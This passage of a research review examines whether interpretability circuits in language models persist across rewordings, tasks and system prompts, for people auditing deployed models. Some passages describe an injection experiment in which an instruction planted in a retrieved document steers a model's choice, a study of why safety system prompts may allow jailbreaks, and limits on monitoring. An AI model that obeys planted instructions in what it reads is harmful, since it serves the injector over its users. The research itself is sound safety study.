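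Two heads, 4.4 and 9.9, supported the loop in both conditions, but in the natural condition they reached full strength only after the phrase had repeated a couple of times. Head 8.12 supported the loop in the natural condition and opposed it in the copying condition, and head 10.2 was active almost only in the copying condition. When the model chose its words partly at random, copied loops mostly kept the same text after several repetitions, while natural loops were more likely to change into other loops.

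Mahaut and Franzon conclude that distinct mechanisms produce the same repetition. Their evidence is suggestive, because they estimated each head's contribution from its output and did not ablate heads to test which ones were necessary for the loop. The response to random sampling is also indirect evidence, since the model was initially less confident in the copying condition and sampling depends on confidence. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, both conditions relied heavily on the same two heads.

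### Why some circuits are interchangeable and others are not

These results seem to conflict with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that the different circuits for rare and common words in a copying task were largely interchangeable. Part of the conflict disappears when the comparison is between similar tasks. Sequence completion, which also consists of copying from an earlier repetition, is the one task for which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions. The studies also changed different things and tested the results in different ways:

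| What changed | Study | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the words are | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Transfer, and whether edges specific to one condition help on others | Different edges, largely interchangeable |
| Extra mentions of a name | Nainani and colleagues | Running the old circuit, then a new search | Same heads, extra edges |
| Name order and wording | Franco and colleagues | Clustering of single-prompt circuits | Mostly shared heads, different signals |
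| Complexity, syntax, position and labels | Rai and colleagues | Transfer in both directions | Mostly one-way transfer |
| Sentences and target words | Punzo and colleagues | Transfer, and some new searches | Partial transfer, failure when both change |
| Text before a repeated phrase | Mahaut and Franzon | Each head's effect on the output | Some shared heads, some specific to one condition |

Changing how common the words are doesn't affect the prompt's layout, so the answer stays in the same position, the same rule finds it, and a head that matches repeated words can work as before. Most of the changes that caused trouble affected the cue that identifies the answer. If two names are reversed, "the second item" no longer picks out the right one, and if Mary is mentioned an extra time, repetition no longer singles out John. Moving the target to the end of the list changes the position the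 model has to retrieve it from. But a change in layout doesn't always matter. Circuits for three ways of phrasing an addition question scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on each other's prompts.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits transferred better in one direction than the other, but two further checks, on condition-specific edges and on swapped internal states, suggested a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran neither check, so their 86 one-way pairs could reflect a single mechanism that some searches only partly recovered. Their clearest two-way failures are harder to explain this way, because each circuit works well on its own prompts but loses a substantial part of its performance on the other's.

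The studies also describe the model at different levels of detail. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reused all of the circuit's heads, while Franco and colleagues found two distinct families of circuits for the same task in the same model. Both findings can be right because Franco and colleagues also compared the signals that pass between heads. An auditor who checked only the list of heads would conclude that the circuit had persisted and miss that head 9.9 was now selecting the name on a different basis.

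Changing the order of the names in GPT-2 small's prompts is the best-supported case of a rewording that changes the computation, since three groups found an effect by different methods. Nainani and colleagues traced a difference in performance to a head that favours the first name, Franco and colleagues found separate clusters with different signals, and Rai and colleagues found that the ABBA circuit recovers little more than half of the model's performance on BABA prompts. The effect does not appear in every model. Pythia-160M's circuits hardly group by name order, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the ABBA circuit scores 0.85 on both orders. A rewording that is harmless in one model may therefore not be harmless in another.

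## What a component does outside the prompts it was found on

Studies of reworded prompts describe heads by names such as "Name Mover" and "Duplicate Token Head", which researchers chose after examining the heads on one narrow task. A name can accurately describe what a head does on that task's prompts but cover only one use of a broader function. An auditor who relies on the name may then mispredict the head's behaviour in deployment, even if the head works as before.

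### How a head earns its name

Wang and colleagues identified the Name Movers in three steps. They first used path patching on IOI prompts to find the heads that raise the logit difference most, which were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They then found that, at the last word, these heads give the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention. Finally, to check that the heads copy names, they took the model's internal state at a name and calculated what each head would output if it attended only there. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

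A reversed version of this test checks whether a head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, scored 98% on it, compared with 12% for an average head.

All this evidence concerns names, so it does not show whether the same heads also copy or suppress cities, verbs or single letters. A table in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lists head 9.9 as both a "name mover" and a "letter mover", a second label that comes from a different task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this way of naming heads because it sorts them into separate types, which hides how they are related, and because one head can have several functions.

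### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the web text used to train GPT-2. They found that its main role is to stop the model from repeating words:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
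3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the IOI task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head seems harmful only because "Mary" is the right answer. In ordinary text, it improves the model's predictions on average.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's behaviour. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

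The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token would make the head lower that same token's logit more than almost any other. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token would draw the head's attention to an earlier copy of it more strongly than to any other token. These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the account by ablation. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved:

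share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the whole head ablated)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on the output, and 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. A share of 77% means that if ablating the head shifts the output by 0.100, keeping only copy suppression leaves a shift of 0.023. These figures cover only the head's direct effect, and the account cannot be used to predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

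Head 10.7 had also been labeled an "anti-induction head". When a sequence of random tokens repeats, these heads lower the probability of the token that came next the first time. Head 10.7 scores higher than any other head in GPT-2 small both on this test and on suppressing names in IOI. The labels came from different narrow tasks but seem to describe the same function.

Copy suppression also explains 39% of the self-repair seen in the IOI circuit. When researchers ablate the Name Movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens. The negative heads apply the same rule as before to this weaker prediction, so they suppress it less.

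An auditor who knew head 10.7 only as a Negative Name Mover would expect it to do nothing on a prompt without names. The auditor might then find it active there and wrongly conclude that its role had changed, when the label was too narrow. The head's effect on accuracy is also a poor guide to whether its function has persisted, because suppressing a repeated word can improve or worsen the model's prediction, depending on the sentence.

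### A neuron that seemed to have three meanings

A broader function is sometimes harder to find. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 Google language model. They used the common method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most and looking for what those sentences share.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the same model differed between datasets. In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

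Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets selected using a random direction in BERT's internal space, so a convincing pattern is weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, and partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other and to differ from the top ten in another dataset. Some patterns did generalise. For 27.0% of the neuron-word pairs they tested in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose.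 Only 7.4% of pairs showed this pattern in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

The study recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7 meets a higher standard because it covers a broad sample of ordinary text and predicts what happens when most of the head's activity is removed.

### The same heads in another task

A head with a general function should appear in the circuits of several tasks, just as the crab's LPG neuron can belong to two networks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A typical Colored Objects prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

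Of the 32 most important heads for IOI and Colored Objects, 25 belong to both circuits. Duplicate Token and Induction Heads detect the repeated word in both tasks, but the rest of each circuit uses that information in opposite ways. In IOI, the repetition marks the name to avoid, and inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from it. In Colored Objects, the repeated word "pencil" identifies the object being asked about, and three "content gatherer" heads use it to steer the mover heads towards the right colour.

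Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are important only for IOI. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads still attend to all the colours but don't favour the wrong ones, so they don't help the model choose. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so this does not show that the model could have solved the task unaided. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, even though the prompts were very different. This is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than the gain in accuracy. A connection can therefore remain available on prompts where it normally does nothing useful.

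Searches on narrow tasks can also make a shared mechanism look specialised. Putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before "The capital of China is" makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo", an effect called contextual entrainment. Earlier work found attention heads whose removal reduces this effect and described them as largely specific to one kind of fact. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for 19 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

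Each set of 80 heads received a score for how much of the distractor's effect its ablation reversed, where 1 means all of it and a score above 1 means the ablation more than cancelled the effect. Heads found on one relation scored an average of 1.40 on that relation, and heads found on a mixture of relations scored 1.46. Heads that many of the separate searches found scored 1.35, while rarely found ones scored 0.08. Most of the effect therefore comes from heads shared across searches, although transfer was still strongest within a single relation.

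### Consistency and specificity

A component shared by two tasks may belong to a common algorithm, or the model may need it for almost every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science exam questions, one easier and one harder.

They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured two properties:

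- Consistency: the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, which they call reuse.
- Specificity: how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other circuits lowers it by an average of 59, the specificity gap is 1 point. Li and Subramani ran the tests with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradients differently:

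| Units in the circuit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they ablated with average values instead of zeros.

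MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B is an extreme case, with 26 MLP blocks in the model and a limit of 24 components in each single-example circuit. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 components are MLP blocks. When circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and the model has only 26, circuits for different tasks will almost inevitably overlap. But the specificity gaps are also small in Llama and Qwen, whose circuits contain many more attention heads.

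A small gap could also mean that ablating either circuit damages the model so badly that it fails at everything. To find task-specific components that this damage might hide, Li and Subramani took pairs of circuits and ablated only the components exclusive to one of them. Ablating those exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

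Merullo and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they compared only attention heads and traced what those heads did. Overlap alone would not have justified their conclusion that the two tasks share a mechanism.

Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

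Sparse features, which researchers hoped would be easier to interpret than neurons, were about as specific as neurons in Gemma 2 2B and only slightly more consistent. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from one example to the next. Rewording the sentence might therefore remove the recurring part of such a circuit without changing how the model selects the name.

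### Heads that do the same thing everywhere

Some heads recur because they do much the same thing on any text. Adler and colleagues measured this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They recorded how much attention each type of token gives to every other type, averaged over 2 million tokens of ordinary text. They used these averages to predict each head's typical output, and ranked the heads by how far their actual average output differed from the prediction.

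The top twenty heads include three Induction Heads and five Name Movers or Backup Name Movers. Several of the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads that supply them with information rank near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest that the early heads mark every token in the same way, before the model has computed which marks are relevant, and the later heads retrieve the relevant ones.

If so, finding the early heads at work on a new prompt is little evidence of whether the IOI circuit is operating, because they mark repeated tokens in any text. A change in the computation is more likely to show in the later heads. However, a low-ranked head may still respond to context, because the ranking averages over many contexts and can cancel out differences between them. Head 10.7 is not in the top twenty, even though its activity depends on what the model is about to predict.

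The number of tasks a head serves also seems to depend on its role. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied prompts that teach a task through worked examples. The heads that identify the possible answers overlapped more across seven datasets than the heads that match a question to its answer.

### How the choice of unit affects a claim of persistence

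When circuits are compared by whole components, high overlap is weak evidence that the mechanism has persisted. Suppose an auditor extracts one circuit from plain prompts and another from deployment prompts, and finds a component overlap of 0.60. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by almost as much. Low overlap is more informative, provided that the auditor used the same method both times and repeated searches on the plain prompts agree well with each other.

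For neurons, by contrast, high overlap between contexts would be good evidence of persistence, because circuits for different tasks share almost no neurons, except for the two sets of science questions. Low overlap between two examples would be weak evidence against persistence, since most neurons in an example's circuit do not recur even when the task and the type of prompt stay the same.

To claim that a circuit persists, researchers therefore need to specify the unit they are comparing and measure two baselines, the overlap between repeated searches and the overlap between unrelated tasks. If the two baselines are close, overlap can't show whether the circuit persists at that level of detail.

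A claim about a component's function is easier to apply in a new context. If McDougall and colleagues are right, head 10.7 will lower the logit of a word the model is about to repeat, whatever the task. An auditor can check that on deployment text without extracting another circuit.

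## How system prompts and instructions change the computation

Head 10.7 suppresses different words depending on what earlier layers predict, and those predictions depend on everything earlier in the prompt. In a deployed model, the prompt usually begins with a system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before the user's text. The prompts used to discover circuits, such as the IOI sentences, have no system prompt. Adding one can change what each head receives, and therefore how that head affects later heads, even though the model's weights stay the same.

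### How an instruction reaches a later head

The architecture gives a system prompt no special status. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that a transformer has no separation between the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response. All three are tokens in one sequence, and an instruction affects the later ones in three steps:

1. The model processes the system prompt. At each layer, every token gets a key, which helps determine how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive by attending to it.
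2. At each token of the user's text, attention heads bring in some of these values. This adds information about the instruction to that token's residual stream.
3. Heads in later layers compute their attention from the altered streams. They may attend to different tokens, or attend to the same tokens and receive different information.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the states at the system prompt's positions don't depend on the text that follows, because no token can attend to later ones. The system prompt's keys and values are therefore the same for every user message, but tokens in different messages attend to them to different degrees.

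Petrov and colleagues worked out what text placed in front of a message can do within a single attention layer:

new attention to a token = (1 − s) × old attention

new output = s × b + (1 − s) × old output

Here s is the share of attention that goes to the added text, and b is the average value the added text supplies. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Mary" and 20% to "John". If a system prompt takes half of the head's attention, "Mary" gets 30% and "John" gets 10%. "Mary" still gets three times as much attention as "John", but the head's output now also contains information from the system prompt.

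This limit applies only while the layer's inputs stay the same, as they do in the first layer. The next layer receives streams that contain b, so its heads can change their relative attention to "Mary" and "John". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that learned prefixes (vectors placed in front of the text) significantly changed attention patterns in practice, and that longer prefixes changed them more.

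Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced this route through a model. They gave four families of models multiple-choice questions preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They kept the questions on which the passage changed the model's answer from the correct one to that wrong one. They reran the persuasive prompts, each time replacing one component's output with the output it had produced after the neutral sentence. Most of these replacements made almost no difference, but replacing the output of a few attention heads in the middle layers recovered much of the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-3, the most important was head 17.24 (layer 17, head 24).

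Head 17.24 copies whichever answer option it attends to, and the persuasive passage changes where it attends. Heads in earlier layers pick up keywords from the passage and alter one feature in the representations of the answer options, which makes head 17.24 attend to the wrong option. An auditor who described the head's role as copying would be right about both prompts, but to predict the answer, they would also need to know what controls its attention.

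### The same facts under different instructions

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested whether an instruction changes how components affect one another. Their prompts specify whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C is present in a small graph. The instruction is one of two questions, either whether the path from A to B to C is complete or whether the direct arrow A→C is present. The facts and the surrounding wording stay the same. The main comparisons use graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers.

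They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they selected three attention heads at increasing depth and one later point in the residual stream. At each site, they found the direction in which activity differs between the two instructions, and measured activity along it in standard deviations. They then pushed a head's output two standard deviations up and, in a separate run, two down, and recorded the later site's activity in each run:

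influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the later site's activity after the upward and downward pushes. The pushes are 4 standard deviations apart, so dividing by 4 gives the effect per standard deviation. If the later site is at 0.05 after the upward push and −0.05 after the downward one, the influence is 0.025. The rest of the model keeps running, so the measure includes indirect effects through other components as well as any direct effect.

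In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on all three later sites changed with the instruction:

| Influence of the first head on | "Is the path complete?" | "Is the direct arrow present?" |
|---|---|---|
| Second head | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| Third head | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

A list of components would be the same for both instructions, but the first head's influence on the third more than doubles from one instruction to the other. All these influences are small. Even for the largest, pushing the earlier site by one standard deviation moves the later site by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

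Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changes more between instructions than the pattern of importance. They measure a site's importance by how much worse the answer gets when they replace the site's activity with its average. The result depends on including the residual stream, which accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance pattern's squared length and so keeps that pattern from changing much. Among the three heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. In Gemma-2-9B, the relative sizes of the influences among the heads hardly changed.

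### An edit that changes which fact the model uses

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Mohapatra and Bassett that kept the written prompt fixed. They used two questions that differ by one character, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. For each question, they averaged the residual stream just before layer 12, from the fact number to the end of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other. They added this difference to the residual stream when the model processed a question about Fact 1, and subtracted it when the question was about Fact 2.

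In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts imply opposite answers, and left it correct on all 512 prompts where they imply the same one. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

After the edit, the heads responded to the other fact. In Gemma's head 32.7, changing Fact 1 originally had a large effect on the output (a mean squared change of 16.4), while changing Fact 2 had little effect (0.2). After the edit, the mean squared change was 0.1 for Fact 1 and 16.7 for Fact 2, even though the prompt still asked about Fact 1. The edit also moved the influences between sites close to the values they have when the prompt actually asks about the other fact. Measured by squared distance, it closed 93.2% of the gap in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

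To test whether the change in influence matters for prediction, Mohapatra and Bassett built two response maps for each prompt, one with the edit and one without. Each map predicts how the third head's output will change when the second head's output changes. They estimated the maps from controlled changes to the second head's output, then tested them by replacing that output with the one the head produces when one fact in the prompt is different. The map for the model's current state (with or without the edit) had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps in Gemma and 5.0% lower in Qwen.

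These percentages compare the right map with a blend that is half right, so they don't show how badly the map from the other state would do. Even the right map predicts poorly in Qwen, where its error is 81% of the error from predicting no response at all, compared with 18% in Gemma. The case that a head's effect depends on the model's internal state is therefore much stronger for Gemma, at least for this pair of heads. Each map was also tested on the same prompt it came from, so the experiment does not show that an auditor could measure a map once and use it on new prompts.

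The facts in a prompt can also alter an interaction. The researchers asked versions of both models fine-tuned on graph tasks whether two arrows were both present. They applied the same push to the second head when the arrow in question could affect the answer and when it could not. The third head's squared response was larger when the arrow could affect the answer, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen. In Gemma, the increase came from only one of the two arrows.

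### Whether a few heads carry the instruction

Mohapatra and Bassett's results suggest that the instruction is spread across more than a handful of heads, so an auditor probably couldn't rely on checking just a few under each new system prompt. With the edit in place, restoring either the second or the third head to its unedited output undid only 0.6–1.6% of the shift in the answer's logits. After the edit, a typical head in the later layers had switched most of its response to the other fact.

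Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to transfer an instruction by transferring the activity of selected attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads impaired arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt reversed 82% of the impairment, so that activity seemed a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

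Moving these heads' activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But activity from another prompt with the subtraction instruction raised it by 1.34. Other candidate answers also became more likely, so the heads carried general information about the prompt. None of the heads Quirke tested cleanly transferred a computation. The tests covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and could have missed a transferable instruction in other components.

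The form of the instruction also affects which attention heads matter. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) set about 50 simple tasks using either examples or instructions. A prompt could give several countries with their capitals, or say "Map a country to its capital city". For each format, they inserted each head's typical activity on the task into an uninformative prompt, and listed the 20 heads that did most to produce the right answer. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would give less than one shared head in either model, but most of the heads still differed.

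Part of the difference may come from the test, because the uninformative prompts also differed. The researchers shuffled the answers in the example prompts but replaced the instructions with unrelated text or an instruction for another task. But in further tests, heads found with instructions were more useful when the prompt gave examples than heads found with examples were when the prompt gave instructions. Davidson and colleagues warn that this dependence on format will make it hard to monitor which task a model is doing in realistic prompts. A circuit found on worked examples may leave out many of the components the model uses to recognise the same task from a system prompt.

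### How far the comparison with a neuromodulator holds

An instruction changes how a model's components interact without changing the weights, much as a neuromodulator changes how neurons interact without changing their wiring. Falcon's first head influences later heads differently under each question, and Gemma's head 32.7 can respond to either fact. As with the crab's ganglion, knowing the parts and connections isn't enough to tell which pattern is occurring.

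Unlike a modulator, which travels by its own route and acts only on neurons with the right receptor, a system prompt passes through the same attention heads and residual stream as the user's tokens, and any head can attend to it. Training can teach a model to give a system prompt more authority, but the markers that set it apart are also tokens. A user's message or a retrieved document can therefore alter the same interactions, as the persuasive passages did.

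Instructions and modulators also differ in timing. A modulator works through chemical reactions that are slow compared with a neuron's spikes, while an instruction takes effect in the same pass through the model that processes the user's text. The instruction doesn't wear off with time, because its keys and values remain available as long as its tokens stay in the context. It can still lose influence in a long conversation, because later text competes for attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* gives the corresponding result for learned prefixes, which should receive a small share of attention when the input is much longer than the prefix.

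The most important difference is that a modulator changes the neuron or synapse itself, so the same input produces a different response. An instruction changes only the inputs to an attention head, which always produces the same output from the same inputs. The ordinary signals between components carry the instruction's whole effect.

This distinction is partly a matter of description, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved. Take an attention layer followed by an MLP block whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output at some token without the system prompt, and a′ its output with it. The MLP block would produce the same result if the system prompt were absent and W changed by:

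ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose we use single numbers in place of vectors, with W = 2, a = 3 and a′ = 4.5. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, so the changed weight is 3. The changed weight times the old input is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the original weight times the new input, 2 × 4.5. A full transformer also needs a second correction, which adds a vector.

An instruction can therefore be described as a temporary change to the MLP's weights, which makes it look more like a modulator. But the model never computes this change, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. The change also depends on a and a′, so it differs from token to token, whereas a modulator in the fluid around a ganglion changes a neuron's properties for every input that arrives while the modulator is present.

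The comparison therefore supports the warning that fixed wiring doesn't guarantee a fixed circuit, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the circuit will change. An auditor of a language model has some advantages over a biologist. The auditor has the full text that alters the model's state, can reproduce that state by rerunning the text under the same settings, and can record every component's activity. Biologists had to work out which modulators were present and what each did to each type of neuron.

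### How deeply twenty system prompts change a model's layers

Mohapatra and Bassett changed the question and kept the system message the same. Usama and Chang (2026) varied the system prompt in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They ran 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 general queries, each without a system prompt and with 20 different ones. They counted how many of each model's layers represented the query differently.

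They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a given layer, X is a table of activity without the system prompt, with one row for each token of the query and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Y is the same table with the system prompt. After subtracting each column's average:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens keep the same relationships to one another and 0 if those relationships have nothing in common. With a single dimension, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three tokens have activity 1, 2 and 3. If a system prompt changes these values to 1, 3 and 2, CKA is 0.25.

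Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its CKA, averaged over the queries, fell below 0.95. The percentages below are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Domain | A physics professor at MIT | 26.2% |
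| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | A helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar gap, with persona prompts altering 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since persona prompts averaged 13.8 tokens and safety prompts 15.0. The share of altered layers, averaged over all the prompts, also varied by model, from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

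These results are good evidence that even a one-sentence system prompt can reorganise how a model represents a query, but much weaker evidence about the effects of safety instructions. Usama and Chang conclude that a model encodes a safety instruction but that the instruction has only a shallow effect on its computation, which helps explain why jailbreaks succeed. But their queries covered factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking is mostly irrelevant to such queries, so it might alter many more layers when the request is harmful.

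CKA can also miss a real change. If the system prompt changes the three activities from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13, CKA remains exactly 1, because it subtracts the average, which removes any shift common to all the tokens. Under Petrov and colleagues' formula, a prefix that takes an equal share of every token's attention adds the same vector to each token's output and shrinks the rest of that output by the same factor. CKA ignores both effects. A safety instruction that worked through such a shared shift could therefore affect the model's answer while barely lowering CKA.

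Usama and Chang found that the instruction detectably changes activity throughout the model. From that change, a simple classifier could identify which of the five types of prompt was in use, with a mean accuracy of 97.8% and at least 85% at every layer. In the same models, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar representations are, stayed near 1 under safety prompts.

Usama and Chang's group of safety prompts includes one that tells the model it has no restrictions. This prompt lowered CKA in almost the same layers as the restrictive prompts did (a mean correlation of 0.997), and they conclude that the opposite instructions use near-identical pathways. But CKA measures how much a layer's representation changes, not what the change does. Two instructions could affect the same layers in opposite directions, and some layers may be sensitive to any added text.

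The threshold of 0.95 is reasonable, although the paper overstates the case for it. When Usama and Chang compared activity under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but these figures give (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, or about 16. That is still far outside ordinary variation, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when they moved the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99.

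To check that the altered layers affect behaviour, the researchers replaced activity in the five most altered layers with activity from a run without the system prompt, then did the same for the five least altered layers. Replacing activity in the most altered layers had a larger effect on the output in 16 of the 17 models. The test used only ten queries, all requests for Python code, and measured what share of the output's lines looked like code, so it provides little evidence about safety instructions. The method also partly guarantees this result, because a layer that the system prompt hardly changes has almost the same activity in both runs, so replacing it makes little difference.

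Even without these problems, CKA would not show whether a circuit persists, because it describes a whole layer's representation rather than individual heads or edges. A circuit could keep working in a layer whose representation the system prompt has heavily altered, and a head could gain influence over a later head while CKA stays high.

### The missing test of a known circuit

No study appears to have retested a published circuit with and without a realistic system prompt. One likely reason is that the best-mapped circuits, including the one for IOI, are in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI did not train to follow system prompts. The closest test of a known circuit is Rai and colleagues' IOI variant, which adds a sentence about Mary but no instructions. Usama and Chang's prompts are closer in purpose to real system prompts, but real ones are often far longer than 15 tokens, and longer prefixes tend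 to change attention more.

Work on tool output and long conversations also does not include a direct test. Sun and colleagues gave models a query with four web documents and asked for the best source. They then added an instruction to one document telling the model to choose it. As in the factual questions, a few mid-layer heads accounted for most of the change in the answer. This suggests that the same mechanism operates on retrieved text, but the documents were part of a single multiple-choice prompt, and the model was not calling tools or acting on what they returned.

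The closest evidence for long contexts concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text. Researchers usually publish a fixed list of the heads that do this most often. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a short passage in a long document, asked five models to reproduce it, and recorded which heads were copying at each token. The overlap between these heads and a fixed list of the top 20 averaged between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied text at some point.

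The low overlap exaggerates the mismatch because the two sets differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical token, and an overlap of 0.35 means that eight or nine of them were on the fixed list. Still, masking the heads active at each token damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number from the fixed list. Lin and colleagues followed these changes from token to token within an answer. They did not compare the same request at the start of a conversation and after many turns, as an auditor would need to.

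## What fine-tuning does to a circuit

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This changes the model's weights, whereas a system prompt changes only its activity. A typical chat model has been fine-tuned several times since pretraining, the long first stage that produces the base model. An auditor who carries a circuit over from one version to the next is therefore comparing two networks with different weights.

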